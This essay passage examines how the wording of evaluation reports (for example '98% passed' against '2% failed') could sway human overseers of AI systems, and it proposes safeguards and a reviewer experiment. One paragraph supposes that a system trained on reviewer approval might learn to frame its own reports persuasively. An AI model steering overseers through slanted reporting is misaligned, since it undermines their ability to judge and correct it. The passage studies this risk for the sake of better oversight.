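Telling a model to avoid bias doesn't reliably work. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on moral, medical, legal and personal decisions after rewriting the scenarios to stress particular values, time horizons or vivid details. The rewriting changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Across the three main models, ordinary paraphrases changed about 18%, so much of the instability had nothing to do with the intended frame. Existing prompt-based remedies made the models more sensitive to framing. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias made biases in probability judgments and decisions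 slightly worse, although they reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list. *CogBias* didn't test gain and loss wording.

Hwang and colleagues had more success with value alignment. Their method gives the model a stable description of its values, steers its internal activity toward choices consistent with those values, and removes some of the activity that responds to time horizon and vividness. For every type of framing they used, the method reduced how often the model's decisions changed. But the frames weren't equivalent descriptions. For example, one recast a post with "harmful ideology" as a contested idea that opens a debate, which brings up different considerations. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an overseer using a commercial assistant usually doesn't have.

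Standardizing the input is simpler. When Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into a standard form before asking three of the models for advice, the rate at which the advice changed between frames fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. An overseer may not need a language model for that step. Given the number of tests and either the passes or the failures, a short program can calculate the missing count and print both in the same layout every time. It can't recover other facts that the report leaves out, but its output won't depend on whether the report counted passes or failures.

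### Would overseers respond as doctors do?

Technical skill alone is a poor reason to expect overseers to be immune to framing effects. Accountants, who also work with numbers, showed as large a framing gap as students. An overseer who uses summary rates to compare two versions of a system does much the same task as the Geneva doctors who compared two drugs.

Overseers may also get little useful feedback. They may never learn whether an update they rejected would have caused harm, and an update they approved may have been too risky even if nothing goes wrong for a month. They can't always recognize bad output, either. According to the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), more experienced clinicians trusted AI advice less than junior ones did, but clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations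 from incorrect ones. The review isn't about framing, but it suggests that general skepticism isn't enough for an expert to know which particular report to doubt.

AI oversight adds a risk that the drug surveys didn't have, because the system under review may write its own report. Suppose a developer trains a system partly on whether reviewers approve its work. At the Geneva rates, reviewers would approve the more persuasive wording about 1.3 times as often as the other, so training would tend to reinforce it. This could happen without any intention to mislead, and a fact-checker would find no false statements. Human writers choose persuasive frames too, but they usually can't test their wording on thousands of decisions. None of the experiments described here shows an AI system learning to do this, so the risk is plausible but not established.

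There is also good reason to expect a smaller effect in practice, because an overseer can open the raw results, read the failed tests and rerun them. Someone who has read 20 failures and knows that 15 are trivial has a better basis for a decision than either the 98% pass rate or the 2% failure rate. But checking the results requires time and access, and a person who approves hundreds of an AI system's actions a day may see only a sentence about each.

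Overseers can also set a threshold before seeing the results. If the rule is to approve an update only when it fails at most 3% of tests and none of the failures is severe, "98% passed" and "2% failed" lead to the same decision. Wording might still influence people when they choose the 3%, but the writer of a later report can't change that wording to suit a disappointing result, just as they couldn't with a fixed reporting format. Requiring overseers to explain how they applied the rule could add some protection, but less if they know that their managers want the product released.

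Repetition may help too. A reviewer who sees similar reports every week learns what failure rate is normal and, like the basketball fans, has less need to infer from the wording whether 2% is good. That knowledge won't help much with a new kind of system or a new test, because there is no usual rate to compare with.

Wording should matter most in close cases. Few overseers would approve a system that fails 40% of its safety tests because they read that it passed 60%. Switching between equally good options matters little, but reviewers can also be evenly divided because the evidence is poor, even when a wrong approval would be very harmful. If wording changed a reviewer's chance of approving a report by 16.5 percentage points, using the favorable version for 100 close reports would produce about 16 or 17 more approvals than using the unfavorable one.

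The effect is therefore most likely to carry over to overseers who read a short summary of an unfamiliar system and have no threshold for judging it, and least likely to matter to those who apply an existing rule to the raw results. For cases in between, we can only guess the size of the effect until someone tests it on overseers.

An AI company could run such a test by randomly assigning its reviewers equivalent versions of real evaluation reports, then recording their decisions and whether they opened the underlying data. If each reviewer judged only one report, the company would need about 135 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Geneva, and more than 1,000 people in total for a gap half that size. Few companies have that many safety reviewers. The test would need fewer reviewers if each one judged many different reports, with the wording of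 each report chosen at random.
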